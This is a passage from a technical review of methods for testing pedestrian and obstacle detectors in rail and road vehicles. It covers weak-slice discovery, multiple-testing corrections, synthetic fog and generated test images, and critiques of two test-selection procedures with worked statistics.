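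The third step assumes that the detector fails more often on clear examples of a real weakness than on doubtful ones. This assumption suits conditions that come in degrees, such as occlusion, better than a condition like an open suitcase, for which the score mostly reflects the vision-language model's confidence. Taking the steepest window is also risky. Zhang and colleagues give five objects as an example of the minimum window size. If five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector fails only on the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version based on rank correlation and a significance test, which performed about as well (an F1-score of 0.78 against 0.77) and remained stable when they corrected for the number of tests. A safety team would do better to use that version.

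To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 public images of everyday objects, traffic and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model and defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to which slice. The main measure, Precision@10, is the share of the ten best matches in a discovered slice that belong to the corresponding defined slice.

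For detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and the next-best method, HiBug2, scored 0.63. HiBug2, which searches combinations of attributes, still scored 0.63 when it used the same language model as GH-ESD. The two methods were nearly equal on the five best matches (0.78 against 0.77), but the gap widened on the best twenty (0.66 against 0.52). For segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.805 and matched 20 of the 21 slices, missing only surfboards on land. Zhang and colleagues tested no other method on segmentation, so that score is hard to judge.

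The benchmark is easier than real data in one important way, because every error in it belongs to a defined slice. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside those slices. A real test set also contains many errors that follow no pattern.

A high Precision@10 is also weak evidence that the description is right. For the slice "person in the car missed", the matching hypothesis was "out of focus person", and it scored 0.9. For aeroplanes whose outlines the model got wrong because something was in front of them, the matching hypothesis was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which also scored 0.9. A team that trusted that description would collect images of custom-painted aeroplanes instead of partly hidden ones. In a separate comparison of the descriptions, a language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 detection hypotheses to be relevant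 to a true slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666 attribute combinations. The same language model had written GH-ESD's hypotheses, which may have helped GH-ESD.

### Weak slices that appear by chance

Any method that examines enough slices will find some that look weak by chance. Nine yes-or-no attributes give 18 slices with one condition and 36 × 4 = 144 with two, or 162 altogether. If the model were equally good on all of them, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about eight. Twenty attributes with three values each give 1,770 slices of one or two conditions, and about 88 false alarms. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight independent tests carry a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

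SliceLine can report slices that did badly only by chance, despite setting a minimum slice size and reporting only the worst few slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider such false discoveries unlikely because of these two safeguards and because a person inspects the reported slices. Suppose a model fails on 5% of 2,000 pedestrians, and each of the 162 slices contains 100 of them and has a true error rate of 5%. If the slices' results were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one showed 11 or more failures. At α = 0.95, SliceLine would give a slice with 11 failures a score of 0.19 and report it. Reporting only the worst slices makes the results more likely to mislead, because luck has affected those slices most. Inspection may not help much either, because a person who looks at 11 failures can usually think of a reason for them.

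One remedy is a stricter threshold of 5% divided by 162, or about 0.03% per slice, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses many real weaknesses. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/162, the second with 2 × 0.05/162, and so on. Slice Finder uses a related method, alpha-investing, which suits a search that tests slices one after another. Each test uses up part of an allowance for false alarms, and each discovery adds to it.

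In *AutoSlicer*, Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022) criticise SliceLine for giving no measure of uncertainty. Their tool draws 20 random resamples of the data, measures how much each slice's result varies between them, and reports slices with a p-value below 1%. This helps in judging a single slice, but it does not solve the problem of testing many slices. On an electricity price dataset, an exhaustive search examined 30,000 slices and reported 317, after removing those contained in others. A 1% test of 30,000 slices could flag as many as 300 by chance alone, so we cannot tell from the count how many are real.

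The most convincing remedy is to confirm the finding on fresh data. The team searches one set of images, writes down a few slices and the rule that assigns images to them, and then tests only those slices on a second set. In the example above, a slice that had 11 failures by luck has about a 1% chance of doing so again in another 100 pedestrians. If the team tests five slices, each at the 1% level, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

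The second set should come from other journeys and be large enough to show the difference, but a rare slice may have too few examples to split between two sets. In that case, the team can use the slice's description to decide what to record next. Fixing a short list of slices before seeing any results, as the RISC procedure does, also keeps the number of tests small, but it prevents the team from discovering slices it didn't expect. Gannamaneni and colleagues do not report confirming their road and rail results on separate images, which is another reason to treat those slices as only suspected weaknesses.

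### Factors that limit performance

Instead of looking for the worst slice, a team can ask how much each factor lowers the score and what is left once it has allowed for the known factors. Heller and Gurung, in *Highly Automated Corner Cases Extraction*, did this for a model that segments street scenes, using 58,809 pedestrians in computer-generated images. They found eight factors:

- the pedestrian's distance, the number of pixels they cover, and the share of their box that they fill
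- their brightness, and their contrast with the background
- how much of their outline borders on another person, a vehicle or vegetation.

For each factor, Heller and Gurung fitted a curve below which the worst 10% of pedestrians should fall. A pedestrian 40 metres away therefore counts as a surprise only if the IoU is unusually low for that distance. They reserve the term "corner case" for pedestrians who are surprising on all eight factors at once, who made up about 0.15% of the data. A corner case in this sense differs from a critical scenario, because the car may still hit a person whom the model misses in the dark, even though the miss is no surprise.

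Curves also show patterns that two categories would hide. The model did best at medium brightness and worse on either side, so comparing only "dark" and "bright" conditions might have shown hardly any difference.

They fitted the curves to 12,597 pedestrians and checked them on the other 46,212. Each curve selected between 9.1% and 10.2% of the second group, close to the intended 10%. This shows that the curves were not fitted to noise, but both groups came from the same artificial city, so the same factors might matter more or less on a real street.

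The search for a ninth factor failed. Most people in the remaining corner cases wore muted colours, which suggested that colour might matter, but the dataset contained too few people in bright clothing to provide much evidence. Heller and Gurung criticise the dataset for this, and a team could add more such people and repeat the analysis.

### Association and cause

A weak slice that survives a test on fresh data shows that a condition and the failures occur together. The condition may still not be the cause. Suppose a model misses 20% of pedestrians at night and 2% by day, whatever they are wearing, and that people in dark clothing happen to appear more often at night:

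| Clothing | At night | By day | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 600 people, 20% missed | 400 people, 2% missed | 12.8% |
| Bright | 200 people, 20% missed | 800 people, 2% missed | 5.6% |

A search without a label for night would find that the model misses people in dark clothing more than twice as often as people in bright clothing. The finding would be true, and fresh data with the same mixture of day and night would confirm it. But a team that responded by collecting daytime photographs of people in dark coats would waste its money.

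All five of the worst Cityscapes slices include dark skin, but only 55% of CLIP's labels for it were correct, and CLIP may be more likely to apply that label to someone standing in shade. The cause of the failures could be skin colour, poor light, a lack of people with dark skin in the training data, or some combination. The cause matters for repairing the model, but if the model does miss people with dark skin more often, they are in more danger whatever the reason.

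The easiest check is to compare examples whose other conditions are similar. In the table, separating night from day makes the effect of clothing disappear. This check works only for factors that someone has labelled, and each extra division leaves fewer examples in each group.

Retraining gives indirect evidence of whether a condition causes failures. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on images matching the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision on bicycles, a standard detection score, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on images of bicycles. The weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the gain. Even at equal learning rates, a gain from weighting would not prove that occlusion caused the original failures.

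The direct way to test a factor is to change it and leave the rest of the image alone. After finding their eight factors, Heller and Gurung did this by darkening images, lowering the contrast, and adding noise, fog, water drops or leaves. The model performed surprisingly well on darkened images, although the darkest pedestrians in the original data had been among those it segmented badly. Some of the link between darkness and poor segmentation may therefore come from other features that dark scenes share. Random noise, which was not one of the eight factors, worsened segmentation far more than darkening did.

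## Altered, simulated and generated test images

Engineers also use alterations like Heller and Gurung's to fill gaps in a test set with scenes they cannot photograph, such as a person on the track in fog at night. Instead of altering a real image, they can render a scene in a simulator or generate an image with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a description.

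### Adding fog to a real image

Fog scatters some of an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight into it. The standard formula, Koschmieder's law, combines the two effects:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−β × d)

J is a pixel's brightness in the clear image, I is its brightness in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The object is d metres away, t is the share of its light that gets through the fog, and β sets the fog's density.

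Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the background behind it 120, and the fog 200. At 100 metres with β = 0.01, t is 0.37, so the coat becomes 141 and the background 171. The difference between them falls from 80 levels to 29, or to 4 with β = 0.03.

Visibility, the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, is about 3/β, so engineers can choose β to match a given visibility. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 for visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. It adds the fog to street scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and provides each scene in one clear and three foggy versions. Real recordings rarely include such matched versions, because nobody can choose the density of real fog or easily photograph the same traffic without it.

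The foggy image can reuse the clear image's labels, since everyone is in the same place. But the formula needs the distance to every pixel, which a simulator can supply and an ordinary photograph does not. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) estimates these distances from the images. If the estimate puts a person at 60 metres when they are really at 100, then with β = 0.01, t is 0.55 instead of 0.37, and the person stands out more than they would in real fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) compares two methods that use the same formula, and attributes the visible differences mainly to their estimates of distance and of the fog's brightness.

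Simpler alterations do not account for distance. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) uses 15 standard alterations, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog. The engineer picks a type and a severity from 1 to 5. The paper uses severity 3 because earlier work found 1 too weak and 5 too strong for the models. This choice makes the test informative, but it does not establish how much snow severity 3 represents.

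### Perturbation loss

Perturbation loss is the fall in a performance metric after an alteration:

perturbation loss = score on the original images − score on the altered images

For a miss rate, the two terms are swapped because lower is better. In Sahu and Carlan's track experiment, artificial fog caused a perturbation loss of 13.81 mIoU points.

A team should report a model's score on the altered images as well as the drop from its original score, because a model with a smaller drop can still perform worse in fog. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 60% loses 20 points, while one that falls from 50% to 35% loses only 15 but is still much worse.

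Because both versions of an image share the same labels, a team can also compare results person by person. Suppose a model misses 30 of 1,000 people in clear images and 80 in foggy ones, a loss of 5 percentage points. If it finds 20 of the original 30 once the fog is added, then 70 people are newly missed, even though the total rose by only 50. The team can inspect those 70 for a common distance, size or clothing colour.

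### Worst-case perturbations

Adversarial examples, mentioned earlier, come from a worst-case search. The usual approach limits the change to each pixel to some amount ε and looks for the set of changes δ, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes the model's error largest:

maximise error(x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Software with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects the error, shift each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

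Shifting each pixel in the worst direction can change a model's score far more than random noise of the same size. In a simplified example, the score is a sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. Shifting every pixel by one level in the worst direction changes the score by 10,000. Shifting each one up or down at random typically changes it by about 100, the square root of 10,000, because most of the shifts cancel out.

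A weather test estimates how well the model performs in a condition it is likely to meet, while a worst-case search tests whether any change within a set limit, however unlikely, could fool it. Weather is not chosen to fool the model, but it can change an image far more than the search allows. A common limit is 8 levels out of 255, and the lighter fog in the example brightened the coat by 101. Passing the search is therefore no evidence that a model can cope with fog, and failing it does not show that fog is a problem.

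Worst-case results matter when someone might attack the system, for example by putting a carefully designed sticker on a sign. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* treats such attacks as a security issue and leaves them out. For weather, a team can look for the worst case within realistic limits by varying β and the brightness of the fog rather than individual pixels.

### Rendering a railway

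In a simulator, engineers control the route, the light, the weather, the camera and everything on the track. For *SynDRA*, D’Amico, Nesti and colleagues used the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to build four railway landscapes of 4 by 4 kilometres from map and terrain data. A virtual train travels through each landscape in both directions with two cameras 3.5 metres above the ground. The dataset has 48 sequences in clear weather, divided between morning, afternoon and evening, and 32 in rain or fog. The rain and fog sequences use only one kind of lighting, so fog at night is missing.

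The simulator creates the labels by giving every virtual object a number and recording, for each pixel, the number of the object visible there. The images are 1,920 pixels wide and cover 90 degrees horizontally, so a person half a metre wide and 200 metres away is only about 2.4 pixels wide. Testing detection at that distance would require a narrower field of view or a higher resolution.

D'Amico and colleagues used the synthetic images for training, not testing. They fine-tuned two segmentation models on a few real RailSem19 images, with and without 200 synthetic ones, and tested them on 5,000 other real images. The synthetic images clearly helped when there were 15 or 25 real training images, but made little difference with 50. In a second experiment, a model had to pick out the train's own track in 465 images from another real dataset. The synthetic images helped when the model was trained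 on fewer than 2,000 real ones.

These results show that the rendered scenes are similar enough to real ones for a model to learn from them, but not that a model which fails in SynDRA's fog would fail in real fog. The synthetic training images in the segmentation experiment came from sunny mornings, and D'Amico and colleagues leave further analysis of the rain and fog images to future work.

Wild and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, describe how an operator could test perception on one particular branch line:

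1. Record the line with sensors on an ordinary train.
2. Turn the recordings into a 3D model of the track and its surroundings.
3. Split the line into situations, such as stations and level crossings.
4. Generate test cases for each situation, adding the road users or other trains that a hazard analysis identified as dangerous.
5. Combine the results into a verdict for the whole line.

Wild and colleagues also list nine requirements for the simulator, including full coverage of the ODD, realistic physics, and consistent data for every sensor. The plan suits railways because the route is fixed and known in advance, so a team can model the actual line instead of a generic one. They cite a study of road images in which differences between places, such as lane width, affected detection more than visual realism did. Their paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, and they know of no simulator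 that meets all nine requirements.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) sent a virtual locomotive through a copy of the Munich North shunting yard in clear midday weather, with plain cubes as obstacles. They tested eight arrangements and seven sizes, from no cube to one 3 metres wide, for a total of 56 runs. The system detected small cubes but became unreliable at about 2 metres and missed the larger ones. Its obstacle detector grouped nearby lidar points into clusters rather than using a learned camera model, and its default settings did not work for large objects.

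Some of the other failures were caused by the system's map, not by detection. The map described a 1.5-kilometre route with only 27 points, so on curves the locomotive stopped for cubes that were beside its path. Anyone who only counted failed runs would have wrongly attributed these failures to perception.

Simulated labels can also leave out objects. Panwar and colleagues label a vehicle only if at least five simulated lidar points hit it. Their labels include at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres but 87.8% overall, because distant vehicles receive too few points. If a detector correctly finds an unlabelled vehicle, the detection is counted as a false positive. A train's perception system has to detect objects much farther away than 40 metres, so missing labels could badly distort its test results.

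### Generating an image to fit its labels

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), Loiseau, Vu and colleagues generate test images from labels. They trained an add-on to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion on street scenes from Cityscapes, so that the model produces a scene matching a given map of labelled pixels. For each test image, they give the model the label map of an existing photograph and a software-generated caption of that photograph, with "in fog" or "in night" added. The label map also serves as the ground truth for the new image.

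The engineer controls the wording of the prompt and two settings. The guidance scale, set to 8 here, determines how closely the image follows the text. The conditioning strength, set to 0.65 for the larger SDXL model, determines how closely the image follows the label map. Neither setting corresponds to a visibility in metres, so the engineer cannot specify fog density as they can with β.

The generated image may also not match its labels. If the label map contains a pedestrian and the diffusion model draws a bush there, a perception model that correctly detects no pedestrian is marked wrong. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an automatic check for images used to test lane-keeping systems. A segmentation model finds the road before and after the edit, and the check rejects the image if the two regions are less than 90% similar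 on the paper's measure. It rejected about 48% of the images edited by a written instruction such as "change season to autumn", and fewer than 1% of those edited by inpainting, which repaints everything except the road.

In a comparison with human judgement, the check accepted 51 images, and people found that the road had changed in three of them. The paper reports this as 3% of all the images, but it is 6% of those the check accepted. If a driving system failed on 5% of accepted images, images with a changed road could account for every failure.

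Even a flawless edit can change the correct output for an image. The lane-keeping study left out snow and rain because a slippery road may call for different steering. In segmentation, it is unclear how to label a kerb covered by snow. Loiseau and colleagues keep the original label. Similarly, the annotators of ACDC, a dataset of real bad-weather images, looked at clear photographs to see what was beneath the snow.

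### Failures that come from the alteration

The lane-keeping study shows how strongly the editing method can affect a result. Its researchers tested a steering model called DAVE-2 in dust storms, forests and at night, and counted the sections of track in which it left the lane or hit something:

| Editing method | Sections with a failure |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 82.5% |
| Inpainting | 12.5% |
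| Inpainting, then refining the whole image | 5.0% |

The conditions have the same names in every row, so the difference comes from how the images were made. People rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic, which suggests that many of the failures in the first row are artefacts. But the lower figures may be too optimistic, because inpainting leaves out the changes a real dust storm would make to the road. Determining which row is closest to the truth would require real images.

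A control helps separate the effect of the difficult condition from that of the generation process. A team can put its images through the same process without adding the condition, for example by regenerating them in clear weather. Suppose a model scores 60% on the originals, 52% on regenerated clear images and 40% on generated fog. Then 8 of the 20 points of perturbation loss come from the generation process, and at most 12 from the fog. In the lane-keeping study, another steering model failed in 25% of sections when images were edited to show sunny, summer and afternoon scenes, even though these scenes were close to the training images.

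Differences in labelling can look like perception errors too. SynDRA labels the patches of sky between branches, while the labels in RailSem19 are much coarser. A model trained on RailSem19 would have a somewhat lower IoU on SynDRA simply because it learned from coarser labels.

Success on artificial test images may not transfer to real ones. *From Filters to VLMs* (2025) tested programs that remove fog from an image before a detector sees it. One program improved detection in artificial fog but worsened it in real fog, lowering mean average precision from 37.32% to 35.63%. According to the study, the program had learned to undo one particular fog formula. A perception model trained and tested with the same formula could also pass because it had learned that formula.

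### Comparisons with real weather

Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation models on artificially altered Cityscapes images and on ACDC, which contains real fog, night, rain and snow. All the models had learned from clear Cityscapes images. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' mIoU scores on the two sets were correlated:

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
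|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The paper concludes that teams don't need to photograph real bad weather. This is too optimistic for safety work, since the correlation for fog is weak. The last row is less surprising, because the alteration makes images brighter, not darker.

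Frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, which suggests that a high correlation does not require much resemblance. Good models tend to do well on most tests, so even scores on clear images should predict performance in fog to some extent. Loiseau and colleagues measured this baseline with 40 models:

| Test images | Correlation with real fog |
|---|---|
| Simple fog alteration | 0.70 |
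| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Clear Cityscapes images | 0.78 |
| Fog from a physical formula | 0.82 |
| SDXL | 0.89 |

For fog, the simple alteration and the smaller diffusion model were no better than clear images. Generated images were much more useful for night, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.85, more than double the figure for clear images. The simple alteration did better here than in the 2025 study (0.70 against 0.349), perhaps because the two groups tested different models.

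The correlations are lower for the classes that matter most. Loiseau and colleagues report 0.56 for people and 0.27 for riders in fog, so someone relying on an artificial test could choose the wrong model for detecting either.

Test images can look more realistic and still be worse at predicting a model's results. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced images closer to real fog than the physical formula did, on a standard measure of similarity between image sets, but the formula predicted the models' results better.

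Scores on artificial and real images can also differ greatly even when they are highly correlated. If three models score 60%, 50% and 40% in artificial fog and 40%, 30% and 20% in real fog, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every score in artificial fog is 20 points too high. A team can use such a test to choose between models, but not to estimate how often one will fail. The team can't easily correct for the difference either, because nobody measured the density of the fog in ACDC.

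All of these comparisons use street scenes. For railways, *OSDaR-AR* (2026) reports that simulated datasets cannot yet fully replace real data. *SynRailObs* (2025), which adds generated obstacles to real railway images, still has visible errors in shadows, lighting and scale.

### Before a synthetic failure counts as critical

The condition must first be possible within the ODD. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar et al.) restricts its search for failures to such conditions and notes that others may need supervision and fallback mechanisms instead. This check is especially important for diffusion models, which can produce almost anything. Loiseau and colleagues generated images of flooded streets and a burning building. Both can happen, but a team has to decide whether its vehicle is supposed to keep driving in such conditions.

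The severity must also be realistic. A team can compare the simulated visibility with weather records for the route and check whether the camera could have recorded the object at all. The train described earlier needs 174 metres to stop. At that distance, with β = 0.03, the difference of 80 levels between the person's dark coat and the background shrinks to 0.4, so an image stored in whole levels would contain almost no trace of the person. The scenario may still be critical for the train, but the remedy is to slow down, because retraining would not make the person visible.

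Finally, testers should confirm the failure on real samples. A few are enough if the weakness is large. Suppose a model misses 3% of people in clear weather and 40% in artificial fog. The team finds 20 real people in fog of similar density, from separate journeys, and decides to accept the weakness as real if the model misses at least three. If the true miss rate in fog is 40%, there is a 99.6% chance of three or more misses. If fog makes no difference and the rate is still 3%, the chance is only about 2%. Twenty people are far too few to measure the miss rate accurately, but they are enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 3%.

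Collecting even 20 examples may be too dangerous if they have to show people on a railway line. *OSDaR-AR* uses augmented reality to place virtual objects in real railway recordings. If a team added a virtual person to a recording made in fog, the weather and the camera would be real, but the software would still have to apply the right amount of fog to the person.

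## Two selection procedures and their results

A team that can measure coverage, search for weak slices and add fog to images still needs a procedure for combining these tools. Sahu and Carlan propose one that looks for gaps in a test set, fills them, and checks whether the model does worse on the new images. Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company Cariad, proposes another in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*. RISC stands for Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. Hüger's procedure starts from a list of dangerous conditions and picks matching frames from existing recordings. Both procedures found far more failures than the tests they were compared with, but part of the increase comes from how the researchers counted them.

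### Looking for defects in the data

Sahu and Carlan take their idea from defect-based software testing. A tester who knows that programs often fail when they divide by zero can write an input that makes the divisor zero, instead of trying random inputs. A "fitness function" then scores each input by how much trouble it causes, for example by counting the errors a calculator program produces when it receives an empty value.

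For a learned model, they treat a dataset's failure to reach the target for a data-quality metric as a defect. Their process has four steps:

1. Choose a data-quality metric and name the defect it addresses. Pair coverage, for instance, addresses a test set that leaves out part of the ODD.
2. Measure it. If the result is below the target, add images.
3. Measure the model's performance on the new images. If the score falls, the images are effective tests. The team can set a minimum fall and filter out images that don't reach it.
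4. Repeat with another metric that addresses a different defect.

Sahu and Carlan call a test set "good" if it gives the model problematic inputs, and "adequate" if it uncovers defects of every kind that safety engineers have identified as critical. Adequacy therefore depends on the choice of metrics. They leave that choice to later research and observe that developers tend to use the metrics they have tools for or experience with.

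Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) describe their own tool, *nn-dependability-kit*, open-source software for gathering safety evidence about neural networks. Its main functions include k-projection coverage, perturbation loss and a monitor that runs alongside the finished model. It can also suggest which image to collect next. Six photographs of a motorway near Munich covered 32 of 57 pairs of conditions, and the tool suggested adding a dry, cloudy night on the inner lane of a right-hand bend, which would cover seven more pairs. Audi used a proprietary version to assess a component for automated motorway driving.

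### Stop signs

In the first case study, Sahu and Carlan tested a network that recognises stop signs, using the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues describe the benchmark in *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*. It contains more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, and some classes have many more images than others. The distance, light and weather vary, and some signs are partly hidden. Each image is cropped around one sign, so the test measures whether the network can identify a sign, not whether a car would find it in a street scene.

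| Altered images | Error measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic snow | Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial noise | Other signs taken for stop signs | Not reported | 25.82% |
| Images generated to fill gaps in neuron coverage | Stop signs missed | 3.33% | 98.33% |

The snow result is the most useful of the three. The test set did not include snow, which a car in Germany will certainly encounter. The nearly tenfold rise in misses justifies photographing stop signs in snow, although the 32.6% figure is not yet an estimate for real snow.

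The 98.33% error rate probably means less, although it looks far more alarming. A network guessing at random among 43 classes would miss 42 of every 43 stop signs, or 97.7%. The network therefore did no better than guessing on the generated images, which is what would happen if they no longer looked like stop signs.

Sahu and Carlan then added the toolkit's monitor, which *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) had already tested on GTSRB stop signs. The monitor stores the on-off patterns of selected neurons for every training image that the network classified correctly. It raises a warning when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for its class by more than a set number of neurons. With a limit of three neurons, it flagged 4.58% of the images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages are rough, since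 they are consistent with 11 flagged images out of 240, of which six were misclassified.

With the monitor in place, the miss rate on snowy images fell from 32.6% to 7.9%, counting only the images the monitor did not hold back. How much of an improvement this is depends on how many images it held back, and the two rates imply a minimum. Without the monitor, the network would miss 326 of 1,000 snowy stop signs. If the monitor held back only misses, it would have to remove 268 images to leave 58 misses among 732. If only half of the removed images were misses, it would have to remove about 590. In such snow, a car would get no answer for at least a quarter of the stop signs it passed, and possibly for more than half, so it would need another way of knowing where to stop. The monitor helped much less against adversarial noise, where the false positive rate fell only from 25.82% to about 22.5%.

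### Railway track

The second case study is the RailSem19 track experiment described earlier. It used DeepLabV3Plus, a standard segmentation model, which Sahu and Carlan shrank to fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

This test set reached 99.71% pair coverage without any fog, covering 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. At most two more images would have covered the rest. Sahu and Carlan had chosen the labels by hand, and they noticed that fog was missing when they considered what else belonged on the list. This was the most valuable discovery in the case study, and none of the four steps would have produced it.

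The fall of about 14 points in mIoU came from adding synthetic fog to all 1,000 test images, which replaced the test set instead of extending it. A team that adds a few foggy images to the clear ones should score the foggy ones separately in the third step, or the overall average will hide most of the fall.

Random noise did much more damage. Sahu and Carlan added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is about 26 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The mIoU fell from 57.89% to 4.83% in their table, or 4.93% in their text, so the model had stopped working. If the mean covers the 20 classes they list, their IoUs add up to only about 97 percentage points. Sky and vegetation at just under 50% each would account for that total, leaving nothing for track or people.

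### Does a falling score identify a useful test?

Noise lowered the mIoU by 53 points and fog lowered it by 14, so the noisy images are nearly four times as effective by the rule in the third step. Completely black images would probably rate as even more effective. Any strong enough distortion will lower the mIoU, whether or not a train could encounter it.

The rule can also reject tests that matter. Cheng and colleagues applied seven kinds of alteration to GTSRB images and found that their traffic-sign network lost almost none of its confidence in fog or haze, although it was weak against snow and adversarial noise. A team that kept only images that lowered the score would discard the foggy images. It would then have no record that the network can cope with fog, and its tests would not detect whether later training made the network worse in fog.

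A team can use a fall in the score to decide where to investigate and collect more images, but a fall is a poor reason to keep or discard an image. Before seeing the score, the team should decide which conditions are relevant, because a dramatic result makes any condition look important.

Sahu and Carlan recognise part of this problem. They want engineers to filter the toolkit's suggestions, which might combine sun, snow and a rainbow, by how likely each combination is in real life. They also want someone to check whether an adversarial failure could occur within the ODD. But neither check is one of the four steps, and the case studies do not include either check for noise or for the generated stop signs.

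Both checks can take little effort. To judge the noise, an engineer could film a motionless scene at night with the train's own camera and measure how much each pixel varies between images. If the standard deviation is 0.02, a test at 0.1 represents a faulty camera. The engineer could also show the altered stop signs to a few people. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues report that people recognise road signs with near-perfect accuracy, even from cropped images, so a picture that nobody can identify should not count against the network.

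Sahu and Carlan suggest using the discovered weaknesses to improve the model, but they did not retrain either network in their case studies, so it is unclear how much the process would help.

### Starting from a list of dangers

Hüger starts from safety concerns. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for 15 to 25 slices that could be dangerous for a pedestrian detector in German cities at speeds up to 60 km/h. He also asked why each slice was risky and for a simple way to recognise it in data. He then reviewed the list by hand and kept six slices. He dropped pedestrians at crossings, despite their clear importance, because no simple signal could identify them reliably.

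The language model is meant to remind engineers of obvious conditions they might forget, and Hüger leaves the final decisions to people. The experiment does not test how well this works. Most engineers would list night, glare and half-hidden pedestrians anyway, and there was no comparison with a list written unaided.

Each slice has a weight w, where

w ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

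Severity is how bad a missed hazard could be, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the model too much. Hüger defines detectability as how difficult the condition is for the model, but the formula divides by detectability, so a higher value must mean an easier condition.

| Slice | How the program recognises it | Weight |
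|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian hidden by a vehicle | A detected person close to a detected vehicle, or overlapping it | 0.23 |
| Night or low light | Low average brightness and many dark pixels | 0.19 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | A small box around a detected person | 0.15 |
| Glare | Many bright pixels and high contrast | 0.11 |
| Dense crowd | Number of people detected | 0.08 |
| Motion blur | Sharpness in the lowest 10% of all frames | 0.05 |

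The blur rule always flags a tenth of the frames, even if none of them is blurred. Hüger presents all of these as rough signals for finding candidates, not as accurate labels.

The program then ranks the frames by

score = Σ wᵢ zᵢ + λu

where zᵢ is 1 if the frame belongs to slice i and 0 otherwise. The last term can add other evidence, such as the model's uncertainty. The example scores that Hüger gives are plain sums of the weights, so he apparently left this term out.

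A daytime frame scores 0.23 + 0.15 = 0.38 if the detector draws a small box around a pedestrian and that box overlaps the box of a parked van. If the detector also finds enough people to count as a crowd, the score rises to 0.46, the highest in the experiment. A frame with low sun in the lens and no detections scores 0.11. A sharp, well-lit frame with five pedestrians scores 0 if the detector misses all five.

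### What the 98.5% measures

Hüger applied this ranking to 1,000 frames of European traffic and chose the top 200. The frames come from a public dataset by the driving-software company Zenseact, described in *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023). YOLOv8n, a very small detector, was the model under test and also supplied the boxes for the tags. For comparison, Hüger drew 200 frames at random and chose another 200 with a simple rule meant to imitate a person's choices.

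He counts a frame as a critical failure if it belongs to at least one slice and the detector misses at least one pedestrian in it. Such frames made up 34.0% of the random set, 35.0% of the rule-based set and 98.5% of the RISC set.

Most of this difference follows from the second half of the definition. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice and scored zero, so they could not count as critical failures even if the detector missed everyone in them. A random set of 200 contains on average about 73 of the other 366, so its expected share of critical failures cannot exceed 36.6%, however badly the detector performs. RISC chose all 200 of its frames from those 366.

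A fairer comparison would draw 200 frames at random from the 366. The random set contained 68 critical failures. If about 73 of its frames were eligible to count as critical failures, the rate among them was 93%, and the ranking would have raised it to 98.5%. This estimate is uncertain because the random set could easily have contained as many as 85 eligible frames, which would lower the 93% to 80%. But the tags clearly account for most of the increase, and the weights for little of it.

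Failures were also easy to select by tag, because the detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set. With a detector this weak, almost any frame that contains several people is a failure, so RISC was largely finding frames with people in them. In the RISC set, where the detector missed 87.3% of pedestrians, a frame with two pedestrians would have a 98% chance of at least one miss if the misses were independent. The 166 frames tagged for small pedestrians contained 2,210 people, or about 13 each.

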